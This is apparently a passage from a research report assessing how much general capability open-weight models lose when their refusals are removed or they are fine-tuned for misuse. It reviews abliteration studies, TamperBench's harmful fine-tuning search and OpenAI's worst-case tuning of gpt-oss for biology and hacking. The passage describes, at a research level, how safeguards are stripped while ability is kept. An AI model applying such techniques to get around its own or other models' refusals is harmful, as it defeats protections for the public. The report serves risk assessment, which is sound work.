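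Experiments with a much larger model show that the choice of old data matters too. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a mixture of 17 percent medical questions and 83 percent general instructions. They did not have Meta's original instruction data, so they had the model generate 100,000 instructions and used three models to write and grade the answers. The average score on four general tests was 39.00 before training and 39.21 afterwards. When they used public instruction datasets instead, the average fell to between 35.91 and 38.81. With the worst of these datasets, the score on difficult mathematics problems fell from 23.34 to 15.41.

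Ding and Wang did not train the model on medical data alone, so their results don't show how much damage the mixing prevented. They also used a very low learning rate, which may have been enough to protect the model. But a simpler version of their method still reached 38.81. In that version, Llama answered its own instructions and nobody filtered the answers, so someone without access to a stronger model could use it.

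### Data, size and training method

Larger models can collapse too. In *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-7B-Chat on Chinese questions and answers from three fields. After 20,000 medical examples, its score on C-Eval, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 65.2 to 11.3, and its score on school mathematics fell from 55.5 to 1.9. The two scores were 24.2 and 15.5 after 1,600 legal examples, and 10.8 and 0.8 after 40,000 financial examples.

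The datasets differ in more than size, so the amount of data may not explain this. Language models had written the legal answers, which were probably closer to what Qwen would have written itself, whereas the financial answers came from web pages. A fairer comparison is between a whole dataset and a random half of it. Using half the data helped a little, raising the C-Eval score from 11.3 to 14.6 for medical training and from 24.2 to 30.3 for legal training. Format errors also contributed to the low scores. After the medical training, the share of C-Eval answers that followed the instruction to choose one option fell from 87.4 to 22.7 percent, and the score of 11.3 is well below what guessing would give on four-option questions.

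Larger models often forget less, but not always. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), one fine-tuning variant lowered the general performance of models of three sizes by 7.8, 7.5 and 8.2 points, so the loss was about the same at each size, as it was for the Qwen coding models. The reasoning dataset LIMO allows a rough comparison between a large model and a small one. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on it forgot 2.6 percent of Harmon and colleagues' questions and gained 6.2 percent. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training Llama3-8B-Instruct on the same data lowered its scores in all 14 subject groups of a difficult knowledge test. The two models come from different families and were given different tests, so size may not fully explain the difference.

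The loss in the Llama results also varied by subject, from 12.0 percent in engineering to 5.4 percent in chemistry and only 0.4 percent in biology. An assessor who averaged these figures would overstate the loss for a biological threat and understate it for one that depends on engineering.

A single training run can raise one general score while lowering another. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), training on reasoning examples raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of advanced knowledge and reasoning, from 61.8 to 69.3 but lowered its IFEval score from 64.2 to 54.3. Harmon and colleagues' results differ from Tang and colleagues' in the same way, but here the difference appears within one model.

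The same experiment is an exception to the rule that lower learning rates do less damage. With a learning rate five times lower, the model scored 58.6 on MMLU-Pro and 40.5 on IFEval after one pass through the data. A second pass raised MMLU-Pro to 69.4 but IFEval only to 41.6. Part of the early drop may have occurred because training stopped when the model had only half learned a new way of answering. Joshi and colleagues, whose results favour low learning rates, always trained for two passes and chose their settings by testing abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Without that testing, a low learning rate can't be relied on to preserve those abilities.

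Reinforcement learning appears to do much less damage in Tang and colleagues' data. Across eleven models trained with it, IFEval scores fell by an average of only 0.22 points. But the original models were reasoning models that scored just 36.8 or 58.8 on this test, far below the originals in the main comparison. They may already have lost much of their ability to follow instructions in earlier supervised training, leaving less for reinforcement learning to damage.

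### Agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Some kinds of misuse resemble this more than they resemble answering exam questions. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) compared several datasets for training Qwen3-8B-Base to use tools. Most of the datasets raised the model's scores on reasoning tests, but all of them lowered its scores on general knowledge tests. That may be worthwhile for an agent, because it can look up a forgotten fact more easily than it can make up for weak reasoning.

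Agents can also lose skills during training meant to build them. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model with reinforcement learning on five kinds of agent task and saved copies of it at different points in the run. The final copy solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three copies. Chance accounts for some of this gap. If every copy had the same 30 percent chance of solving a task, at least three of ten copies would solve it about 62 percent of the time, even with no forgetting. The rest of the gap suggests that reinforcement learning does not always preserve what a model has just learned. An attacker could also keep the earlier copies and use whichever works best for a given task.

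Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on science questions and then on using software tools. One run ended with 64.26 percent accuracy on tool use, which would have looked like a success, but the model had lost much of the science it had just learned. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches in the second stage, the model learned tool use and kept the science. Very long training in one field carries a similar risk. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that the theorem-proving model Goedel-Prover-V2 lost its general ability to use tools after training that included 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics.

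### From harmless specialists to misuse

The training calculation is the same whether the examples are harmless or dangerous. If a developer can turn a general model into a coding specialist with a net loss of one or two points, an attacker with similar skill and suitable data can plausibly do the same in a dangerous field. The severe losses don't show that such damage is unavoidable, because in several cases different settings or mixing in a little of the earlier training data would have prevented most of it. These experiments are therefore better evidence about the best derivative someone could make than about a typical misuse derivative.

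Published specialist models are imperfect evidence of how much general ability an attacker's model would lose in fine-tuning. Alibaba, which made the Qwen coding models, has far more computing power, data and experience than most attackers, so a hobbyist may damage a model's general ability more. But many people who publish specialists try to get the highest score on the task they advertise, so an attacker who also tests general ability could preserve more of it than they do.

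Dangerous data may also be harder to find than code or mathematics. Bethune and colleagues' formula predicts that a small dataset will limit the damage, but the 1,600 legal examples still badly damaged a 7-billion-weight model. An attacker with few examples may also be tempted to train on them many times, as Tang and colleagues did with their meal descriptions.

The formatting failures matter more when a program, rather than a person, receives the output. A person asking for advice can read an answer wrapped in Python code or written in the wrong language, but a program that passes the model's commands to other software often can't handle such errors, and one badly formed command may stop the task. The instruction-following losses that Tang and colleagues measured could therefore make little difference to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice but severely impair an agent built from the same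 weights. None of the general tests in these studies measures the effect on agents directly, since they consist mostly of short questions with short answers.

Models rarely refuse harmless tasks, so refusals hardly affect these scores. But a derivative built for misuse usually also has to stop refusing, and an experiment with medical questions or linear equations can't show how much general capability is lost by removing refusals.

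## Tests of refusal-removed models against their originals

Researchers can measure how much capability a model loses when its refusals are removed by giving the original and the refusal-removed derivative the same tasks. In most of these tests, the derivatives do only slightly worse on general questions. Results on security work are mixed, with some derivatives doing better than their originals. A few derivatives do much worse.

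### Security agents

In November 2026 Zabihi and Pelaseyed compared a DeepSeek model and a GLM model with derivatives that third parties had published as refusal-removed. Each model worked as an agent on tasks from CVE-Bench and CyberGym. In CVE-Bench, the agent tries to exploit known flaws in real web applications. In CyberGym, the agent gets a program's source code and a description of a flaw in it, and has to find an input that crashes the program but not the repaired version. The comparison covered 78 CVE-Bench variants (39 flaws, each with and without a description) and 120 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks.

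| Model and test | Tasks | Both succeed | Only original | Only derivative | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 78 | 11 | 6 | 3 | −3.85 (−12.82 to +3.85) |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 120 | 10 | 7 | 9 | +1.67 (−5.00 to +8.33) |
| GLM, CVE-Bench | 78 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 0.00 (−6.41 to +6.41) |
| GLM, CyberGym | 120 | 16 | 6 | 20 | +11.67 (+3.33 to +20.00) |

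Only the GLM result on CyberGym is hard to attribute to chance. The derivative solved 36 tasks and the original solved 22. Both models had the same outcome on 94 tasks. Of the other 26, the derivative solved 20 and the original solved 6. If neither model were better, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. After a correction for making four comparisons, that probability is 3.7 percent. If just one of the derivative's 20 wins had been a tie, it would be 5.9 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold.

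The DeepSeek differences are unresolved and may not be zero. The original solved 17 of the 78 CVE-Bench variants, or 21.8 percent. The interval around the difference includes both a loss of more than half of those successes and a gain of about 18 percent. In a comparison at a higher effort setting, the original solved 22 variants and the derivative solved 14, but Zabihi and Pelaseyed treat that result as exploratory.

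Zabihi and Pelaseyed also obtained results from an outside provider that contradict their one clear finding. On the same 120 CyberGym tasks, the provider's original GLM model solved 69 and its refusal-removed version 56, so the choice of tasks can't explain the reversal. On all 1,507 tasks, the original solved 812 and the refusal-removed version 632. The provider used different agent software, allowed three attempts at an answer and did not record exactly which weights it ran, and any of these could matter. If the provider's original was the same model that Zabihi and Pelaseyed tested, that model solved 22 tasks in their set-up and 69 in the provider's. This gap of 47 tasks is more than three times the gap between the original and refusal-removed models in their own runs.

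Zabihi and Pelaseyed are the chief executive and chief technology officer of Superagent Technologies, which paid for part of the work. Another company donated credits for the provider's runs. Their affiliation with Superagent is less of a worry because they reported no clear advantage for either kind of model and included the evidence against their own result.

A derivative may succeed where its original fails only because the original refused the task, and such successes could hide a loss of skill. Zabihi and Pelaseyed examined 41 cases in which the derivative succeeded and the original failed, and found no refusals. The original had run out of steps in 18 of them, the record showed no finish in 22, and the agent had stopped early in one. But they checked only excerpts, chosen partly by searching for typical refusal phrases. For 570 of the 650 runs by original models, the excerpts contained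 no visible match for the search, so they could have missed a refusal in unusual words.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, had already found gains that refusals don't explain. They gave four pairs of models 30 small security tasks, with five runs per task. A 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model succeeded in 0.7 percent of its runs, and its refusal-removed derivative succeeded in 14.0 percent. A smaller Gemma 4 model never succeeded, while its derivative succeeded in 10.7 percent of runs. Neither version of the larger model refused anything, and both derivatives also did better on ordinary coding tasks, which contained nothing to refuse.

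The developers who removed the refusals may have changed other things about the models too, or the originals may have worked badly with the test software. In pilot runs, several of the originals failed mainly because they didn't use the required format for tool commands, so David and Gervais relaxed the format rules for the main test. The test also could hardly have detected a loss in Gemma, because a model that succeeds in only one run out of 150 has almost no room to get worse.

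In the other two pairs, the refusal-removed model did worse than the original. Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate fell from 5.3 percent (eight runs) to 2.0 percent (three runs). The Llama 3.1 derivative couldn't keep to the tool format at all, so it was useless as an agent in this set-up.

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested defensive work by asking a Gemma model and its refusal-removed derivative to repair security flaws in Java programs. Of the derivative's repairs, 67.8 percent were usable and 32.8 percent compiled, meaning that they could be turned into a working program, compared with 29.9 and 9.0 percent for the original. About 48 percent of the derivative's usable repairs compiled, compared with about 30 percent of the original's. This suggests that the original's refusals don't explain the whole difference, since refusals alone should have left these two rates about equal.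 This is only a rough check, because the two models may have produced usable repairs for different flaws, and a repair that compiles may still leave the flaw in place. In a Qwen pair, the derivative's first choice of faulty line was right only 6.95 percent of the time, up from 4.10 percent for the original.

### How losses vary with model and method

General tests have fewer of these problems because models rarely refuse school mathematics or simple programming. Young's *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (December 2025) compared several methods of refusal removal. Three models have before-and-after scores for three methods, here called A, B and C. The table gives the percentage-point changes on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

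| Model | Original score | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58 | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89 | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of these changes could be noise, but the Yi model's loss of 18.81 points under method A is too large to be noise. That loss is more than a quarter of the model's original score, and it depended on the combination of model and method. Method A did almost no harm to Mistral, and methods B and C caused no measurable loss in the Yi model. Method A's average loss of 7.81 points, which would be 2.31 without Yi, is therefore a poor prediction for any particular model.

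The same Yi derivative lost only 1.56 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, so it would have met a capability floor based on that test alone.

Young suggests that mathematical reasoning and refusal may share some internal mechanisms. Any overlap must be partial, because method B left Yi's mathematics intact. However, Young reports how often the models still refused after method A, but not after B or C. Those methods may have done less damage because they removed fewer refusals. A fair comparison would adjust each method until the derivatives refused equally often, and then compare their scores.

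A larger study from November 2026 partly fills the gap. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) made 42 derivatives of ten models with between 4 and 32 billion weights, and ran five tests on each, covering advanced knowledge, grade-school mathematics, instruction-following and two kinds of short programming task. The derivatives' average scores ranged from 4.2 points below their originals' to 0.9 points above. Some losses on individual tests were larger, such as 13.2 points on one of the programming tests for a derivative of OLMo-2-32B. Young considers differences of one or two points to be noise.

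Young kept only derivatives that, by one measure, had barely changed in their responses to harmless prompts. On average, these still refused 31.5 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 80.2 percent for the originals. Their losses might therefore be small because refusal was only partly removed.

Young also tested eight published derivatives that other people had made from the same models, and four of them refused less than the best of Young's own versions. One derivative of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 percent of harmful prompts, while Young's best refused 14.0 percent. These four had average scores within one point of their originals'. So it is possible to remove nearly all refusals from a model of this size without a measurable loss on short tests.

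Refusal removal can also be done badly. Young tried a variant of one method on four models. On Gemma-4-31B it cut refusals by a further 19.9 points, but the average score fell 21.4 points below the original's. One programming score fell by 53.0 points and the other by 33.6, while grade-school mathematics, judging by the average, hardly changed. Mathematics isn't always the ability most at risk, and a tester who had used only GSM8K would have judged this derivative undamaged. On OLMo-2-32B the same variant lowered the average score by 8.1 points and cut refusals by only another 3.1 points, so heavier damage did not reliably increase compliance.

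Some makers of derivatives judge damage by how far the altered model's predictions for the first token of an answer differ from the original's. This measure is a poor guide. In the 2025 comparison, it was higher for Mistral than for Yi after method A, though Yi's loss was far larger. Across 56 altered models in the 2026 study, it had no correlation with the change in test scores (−0.03). A measure that covered whole answers had a stronger correlation (−0.48). This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting tracks how far a model's outputs move, though the first token alone is too little to measure.

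Results also vary by chance. When Young repeated the process for two small models with a different random starting point, the share of harmful prompts that the derivatives refused changed by a median of 9.4 points. A single attempt is therefore a noisy measure of what a method can do, and someone with enough time can make several attempts and keep the best result.

All of these tests are short. Young's 2026 study limited answers to 2,048 tokens and switched off the models' extended reasoning. A one-point loss that is too small to distinguish from noise in a short test could matter a good deal in a long task. If an agent needs 100 steps and any error makes it fail, lowering its success rate per step from 99 to 98 percent lowers its chance of finishing from 37 to 13 percent. Real agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect.

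### Changes in judgement

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, from July 2026, looks at decisions on which no model has an advantage. A Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model and a refusal-removed derivative of each read the same analysts' notes on 60 companies listed in Warsaw, then predicted whether each share would go up or down. With 18 weeks of data and five answers per question, the four models made 21,600 decisions. The originals never refused, so any difference between an original and its derivative was a side effect of removing refusals.

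Both derivatives were more optimistic than their originals. The Gemma derivative predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and the Qwen derivative 7.4 points more often. Each pair saw the same evidence, and the gap remained in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market doesn't explain it. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence was 0.008 lower in the Gemma derivative and 0.109 higher in the Qwen derivative. The Qwen derivative also chose longer time horizons, picking one week about 55 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for its original.

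Worse instruction-following doesn't account for these shifts. All four models gave every answer in the required format, and the two Qwen models had identical results on the paper's other checks. Gemma showed one modest decline. When asked what would change its mind, the original gave a specific price or level in 95 percent of its answers, and the derivative did so in 85 percent.

The paper argues that such shifts don't count as lost ability, because damage should produce noise and failures to follow instructions, and these changes were consistent. That is a good argument that the models still worked, but it doesn't show that their judgement was as good as before, since a consistent bias can also make decisions worse.

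None of the four models did better than a coin flip on this task, so there was no forecasting skill to lose, but their calibration could still change. If a stated confidence of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance of being right, a model that is right half the time should give 0.5. The Qwen original nearly always gave a figure above 0.6, and its derivative went higher still. On this reading, the Qwen derivative lost some calibration by becoming more overconfident, while the Gemma derivative's calibration improved by a trivial amount.

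Overconfidence could make a refusal-removed model more or less useful for misuse. The model may keep trying where its original would have given up, or it may waste effort on a plan that can't work. The share-price experiment can't show which is more likely, because it covers one task in one language, and the same publisher made both derivatives.

A similar ambiguity affects TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, removed refusals from 13 models with up to 72 billion weights. Scores on general knowledge, science questions and grade-school mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error, with exceptions in two models. TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The test includes questions about conspiracy theories,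 stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what models learn to refuse, so some of the fall may come from reduced caution. A lower score would matter much less to someone who wants the model to write propaganda than to someone who relies on it for facts.

How far the TruthfulQA score falls also depends on the method used to remove refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared an older method with their own on seven models. For a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the older method lowered the score from 70.8 to 63.3, while theirs lowered it to 67.9. Across all seven models, their method reduced the drop by 40 percent on average.

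Side effects like these are easy to confuse with faults in the files people download. In the share-price study, the Gemma derivative came with an outdated prompt template that garbled the instructions in a first run, so the paper discards that run and uses a repeat with the correct template. An earlier pilot compared an original and a derivative that had been compressed with different software, and its main finding did not hold when the models were tested uncompressed. Zabihi and Pelaseyed's GLM derivative also had a different template from its original, although the two gave identical results in the cases they checked. A published derivative may therefore be worse than its original because of faults that are unrelated to refusal removal and that a competent user could fix in minutes.

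### The claim about frontier-scale models

A July 2026 commentary in a counterterrorism journal claimed that refusal removal is uncertain in the largest and most capable models, and that it can degrade performance in many cases. If true, this would support a capability discount for the models that worry assessors most.

The commentary cites two papers for this claim, but neither supports the part about degradation, and the second contradicts it. Wollschläger and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion weights. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, altered 24 models, from 0.6 billion weights to about a trillion (Kimi K2), and report that all of them kept their general ability. MMLU scores fell by 2.8 points in DeepSeek-V3 and changed by no more than 0.6 points in any other model.

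That conclusion also goes further than the evidence. MMLU was the only test of ability, with 25 questions per subject, or about 1,425 in all. DeepSeek-V3's drop equals about 40 questions. The test could not have detected worse performance on long tasks, or in programming, where Young later found the largest losses.

Many of the models also kept most of their refusals. Mistral-Large refused as often after the change as before it, so its steady score doesn't show how successful removal would affect ability. Kimi K2 was the main success. The researchers, who work at the security company Cracken AI and wanted a model for authorised hacking, tried to remove only its refusals on cybersecurity. These fell from 100 to 7 percent on the researchers' own prompts, but only from 88 to 51 percent on prompts from public tests. The model still refused 88 percent of chemical and biological requests. The researchers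 mention public versions of Kimi K2 that refuse far less across all subjects, but give no ability scores for them.

The commentary's word "uncertain" is better supported. Hadetskyi and colleagues classed five of the 24 models as resistant to their method, and model size did not predict which ones. They add that other tools can remove refusals from such models, though across all subjects at once. The failure of one method is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep its refusals.

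The commentary also says that refusal-removed models can get measurably worse and behave quite differently from their originals, citing Arditi and colleagues and *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* clearly supports the claim about behaviour. Arditi and colleagues found little degradation apart from the fall on TruthfulQA, and they warn that their results may not hold for larger models.

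The best evidence for serious damage is the Gemma-4-31B variant that lost 21.4 points, in a study that appeared four months after the commentary. Gemma-4-31B is far below frontier scale, and none of Young's four other edits to it lowered its average score by more than 4.2 points, so the damage came from a particular edit and was avoidable. The paired tests give no evidence that losses grow steadily with size, but they include very few models above 100 billion weights, and those were tested only on a short set of multiple-choice questions.

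Removing refusals completely might reduce general capability more in a trillion-weight model than in a 30-billion-weight one. Testing this would require giving a trillion-weight model and its refusal-removed version the same long tasks, after checking that the modified version no longer refuses. Even if the test showed a large loss, an attacker who tuned the changes to preserve capability might see a smaller one.

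## Experiments that deliberately train for misuse

Most of the derivatives tested so far were made by people who had no reason to look for the most dangerous version of a model. Worst-case fine-tuning imitates the search an attacker would make. Hossain and colleagues did this with many small models, giving each a little training, and OpenAI did it with one large model and a much bigger budget. Both produced models that complied with nearly every request and kept most of their measured general ability.

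### A search with a capability floor

Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, TamperBench, covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of them are versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The team modified each model in nine ways. Two use ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data to represent accidents. Six use fine-tuning on harmful examples, and differ in how many weights they change and in the language and style of the prompts. The ninth disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

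Because results depend heavily on the training settings, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings for every pairing of model and method, about 7,500 trials in all. The researchers scored the results with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a grading scheme. A refusal scores 0, and a compliant answer scores up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing it is.

They then picked the most harmful of the 40 results that stayed within the capability floor, which allows a relative drop of up to 10 percent in MMLU-Pro score.

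For each of the 21 models, at least one modification produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 within the floor. The models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defences reached between 0.86 and 0.90. These scores are the highest from many attempts, but an attacker could have come close without using the best method. The most effective method averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.82 for plain full fine-tuning on harmful examples and 0.81 for LoRA.

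When Hossain and colleagues removed the minimum requirement for general capability and selected the most harmful result, some models had lost much of that capability. Full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 percent to 18 percent. Most questions in that test have ten options, so guessing would score about 10 percent.

The collapse in the 18 percent model came from the way the searchers chose the winner, since the same Qwen3-8B reached at least 0.86 within the floor. Someone who had tested only the 18 percent model could have argued for a large capability discount. An attacker can avoid the collapse by running one general test on each attempt, but a careless attacker who checks only compliance may well end up with the collapsed model.

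StrongREJECT doesn't reliably detect the loss of general capability from narrow fine-tuning, because it scores answers higher for being specific and convincing, and a model that has lost most of its knowledge can still write confident instructions.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on defences against harmful fine-tuning, likewise counts an attack as failed if the model complies but is no longer useful. A defence can therefore succeed either by keeping the model from complying or by making it lose its general ability if it does. The second approach would be a capability discount that the developer built in on purpose.

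Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models of about 8 billion parameters, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general capability. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 percent to between 7 and 9 percent before any attack, and the attacks still made the models comply with harmful requests.

### What the floor leaves out

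The floor is relative to each model's own starting score, and some models started very low. One of the five hardened Llama models, made with a defence called TAR, scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary version. Part of the gap arose because the model often failed to give the letter of its answer, but a grader that ignored the format raised the score only to 24 percent. After the attacks, the TAR model reached a harmfulness score of about 0.76 while staying above its floor. That counts as a success for the attacker, but the resulting model would be of little use, and an attacker could download the ordinary Llama instead. The smallest model in the set, with 0.6 billion weights, would also have little ability even if it kept 90 percent of what it started with.

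Hossain and colleagues ran only smaller searches on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using LoRA and a small set of harmful examples. These models reached 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families, so larger size gave no protection in this range.

However, models with similar harmfulness scores can differ in how dangerous they are. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights and found that the gap in dangerous capability between a safeguarded model and its modified version grows with model size, presumably because refusals block access to more knowledge in a larger model. An assessor who extrapolated from the small models' harmfulness scores would miss this growth.

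The floor also depends on a single test, MMLU-Pro. Hossain and colleagues defend this choice with a correlation. When an altered model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10 percent, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least that much in 79 to 89 percent of cases. This is good evidence that models below the floor are damaged in several ways. But the floor is useful only if models above it are undamaged, and the correlation doesn't address that. Suppose 20 of 100 altered models fall below the floor, and 17 of those 20 have also lost coding ability. The figure for coding is 85 percent whether none of the other 80 models have lost coding ability or half of them have.

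Two results give reason to worry about those other 80. Young's most damaged Gemma derivative got far worse at programming but hardly changed in mathematics. A Qwen model trained on reasoning examples got worse at following instructions but gained on MMLU-Pro, so it would have passed a floor based on that benchmark.

Hossain and colleagues used 560 of the test's questions to save computing time, so a score near 59 percent has a standard error of about two points. The floor allows a drop of about six points. A search that picks the most harmful of 40 results will sometimes pick one that stayed above the floor only because of sampling error.

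So some of the winning models have probably lost more ability than the floor suggests. It would be surprising if most had, because four of the published derivatives that Young tested had lost most of their refusals but no measurable ability. The TamperBench result is best read as showing that an attacker willing to search can make a small model comply while lowering its MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth, and possibly by much less.

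### OpenAI's attempt on gpt-oss

The TamperBench attacks change what a model is willing to do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to change that model's willingness and also to make it as capable as possible at tasks relevant to biological threats and, separately, at hacking.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run for gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, that run would cost a little over four million dollars, so the attacker's budget could approach the computing cost of the original training. The attacker would also have had to match OpenAI's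 training methods, which Wallace and colleagues used, and few real attackers could do that.

The first step was to remove refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying. With mild tuning of the settings, refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0 percent, while scores held up on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. But GPQA questions are short, so these scores are weaker evidence about long tasks.

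For biology, Wallace and colleagues then trained the model further on questions from the field and on using a web browser. They tested it on four sets of questions and compared it with human experts, a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse, and three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). At the time, o3 was one of OpenAI's strongest closed models.

| Type of question | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
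|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | about 20% | above | below | no clear difference |
| Multiple choice on practical know-how | 80% | below | one point above | level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above all three |

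The tuned model's one-point lead over o3 means little, since o3 ranks first on that test as well in OpenAI's model card, which used a slightly different version of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. The released model had scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer, so much of the rise there reflects ability it already had. Training on biology, the expensive part, seems to have added less. If so, an attacker with much less money could get a good share of the benefit, because refusals are cheap to remove and search tools are easy to find.

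### Why hacking scores barely moved

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, which involve breaking into a system or decoding a file to find a hidden string of text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. The team also tested whether models could carry out an attack from start to finish on five simulated networks, and every model scored zero without hints.

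Removing refusals and letting the model browse had both helped in biology, but neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused on the hacking tests, so refusals weren't hiding any ability. After training, the model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 percent of the time.

Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw were general. gpt-oss wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, overlooked hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. It had already had extensive training as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that a little more training in one field did not fix these problems.

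This matters for the capability discount because misuse in hacking is largely limited by general skills that careless fine-tuning can damage. A derivative that had lost some of its ability to follow instructions or use tools would be a worse hacker even if it knew more about hacking. OpenAI's cyber model didn't get worse on a test that depends on those skills, which suggests that the training did them little harm. For hacking, the original model's score was about the best available guide to how well the best derivative would perform.

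Two other methods, training on successful solutions from a stronger model and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, improved the results by no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts could help more. Wallace and colleagues extended the trend in their results and estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional challenges if it could make 367 attempts at each. An attacker who searches public source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but so many failures on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

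A small gain from training can also mean that the trainers missed a way to get a larger one. Wallace and colleagues list several possible reasons: their datasets were small, their agent software was simple, and they did not try adding back documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Their estimate is the worst case that one team could find by August 2025, but attackers can keep working on the same weights with methods developed later.

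### Comparison with o3 and other open models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, classes a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level. An internal advisory group reviewed the results for the tuned gpt-oss and concluded that it did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

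OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not significantly advance it.

That comparison was uneven because the team did not give the rival models the same fine-tuning or tools, which they acknowledge underestimates the worst the rivals could do. The error is on the cautious side for OpenAI's own conclusion, since gpt-oss would have added even less if Kimi K2 had also improved with training. It is more serious for anyone who wanted to know how dangerous open models already were, because the team measured the strongest version of gpt-oss they could make but only the ordinary performance of the other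 models.

A low marginal risk can also be misleading over time. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass the test while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues make this point themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

The comparison is more than a year old. Even in August 2025 it did not include the most capable closed systems, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer product, as High in biology. Open models have advanced considerably since then. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. According to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026), the company said Kimi K3's performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable, a leading closed model. By late November Moonshot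 had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the world's largest open model.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, with the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 trailed them by only a few months on cybersecurity and biology tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. An attacker who wanted help with such tasks would therefore not need to remove refusals, and so would avoid any loss of ability from doing so.

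The finding that a tuned gpt-oss stayed mostly below o3 is not evidence of how capable the best derivatives of these newer models could be, whether or not their developers have run similar tests. The same budget would probably buy less training on a model with trillions of weights. But the attacker would start from a much more capable model, and the biology results suggest that the starting point matters more than the extra training.

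### METR's review

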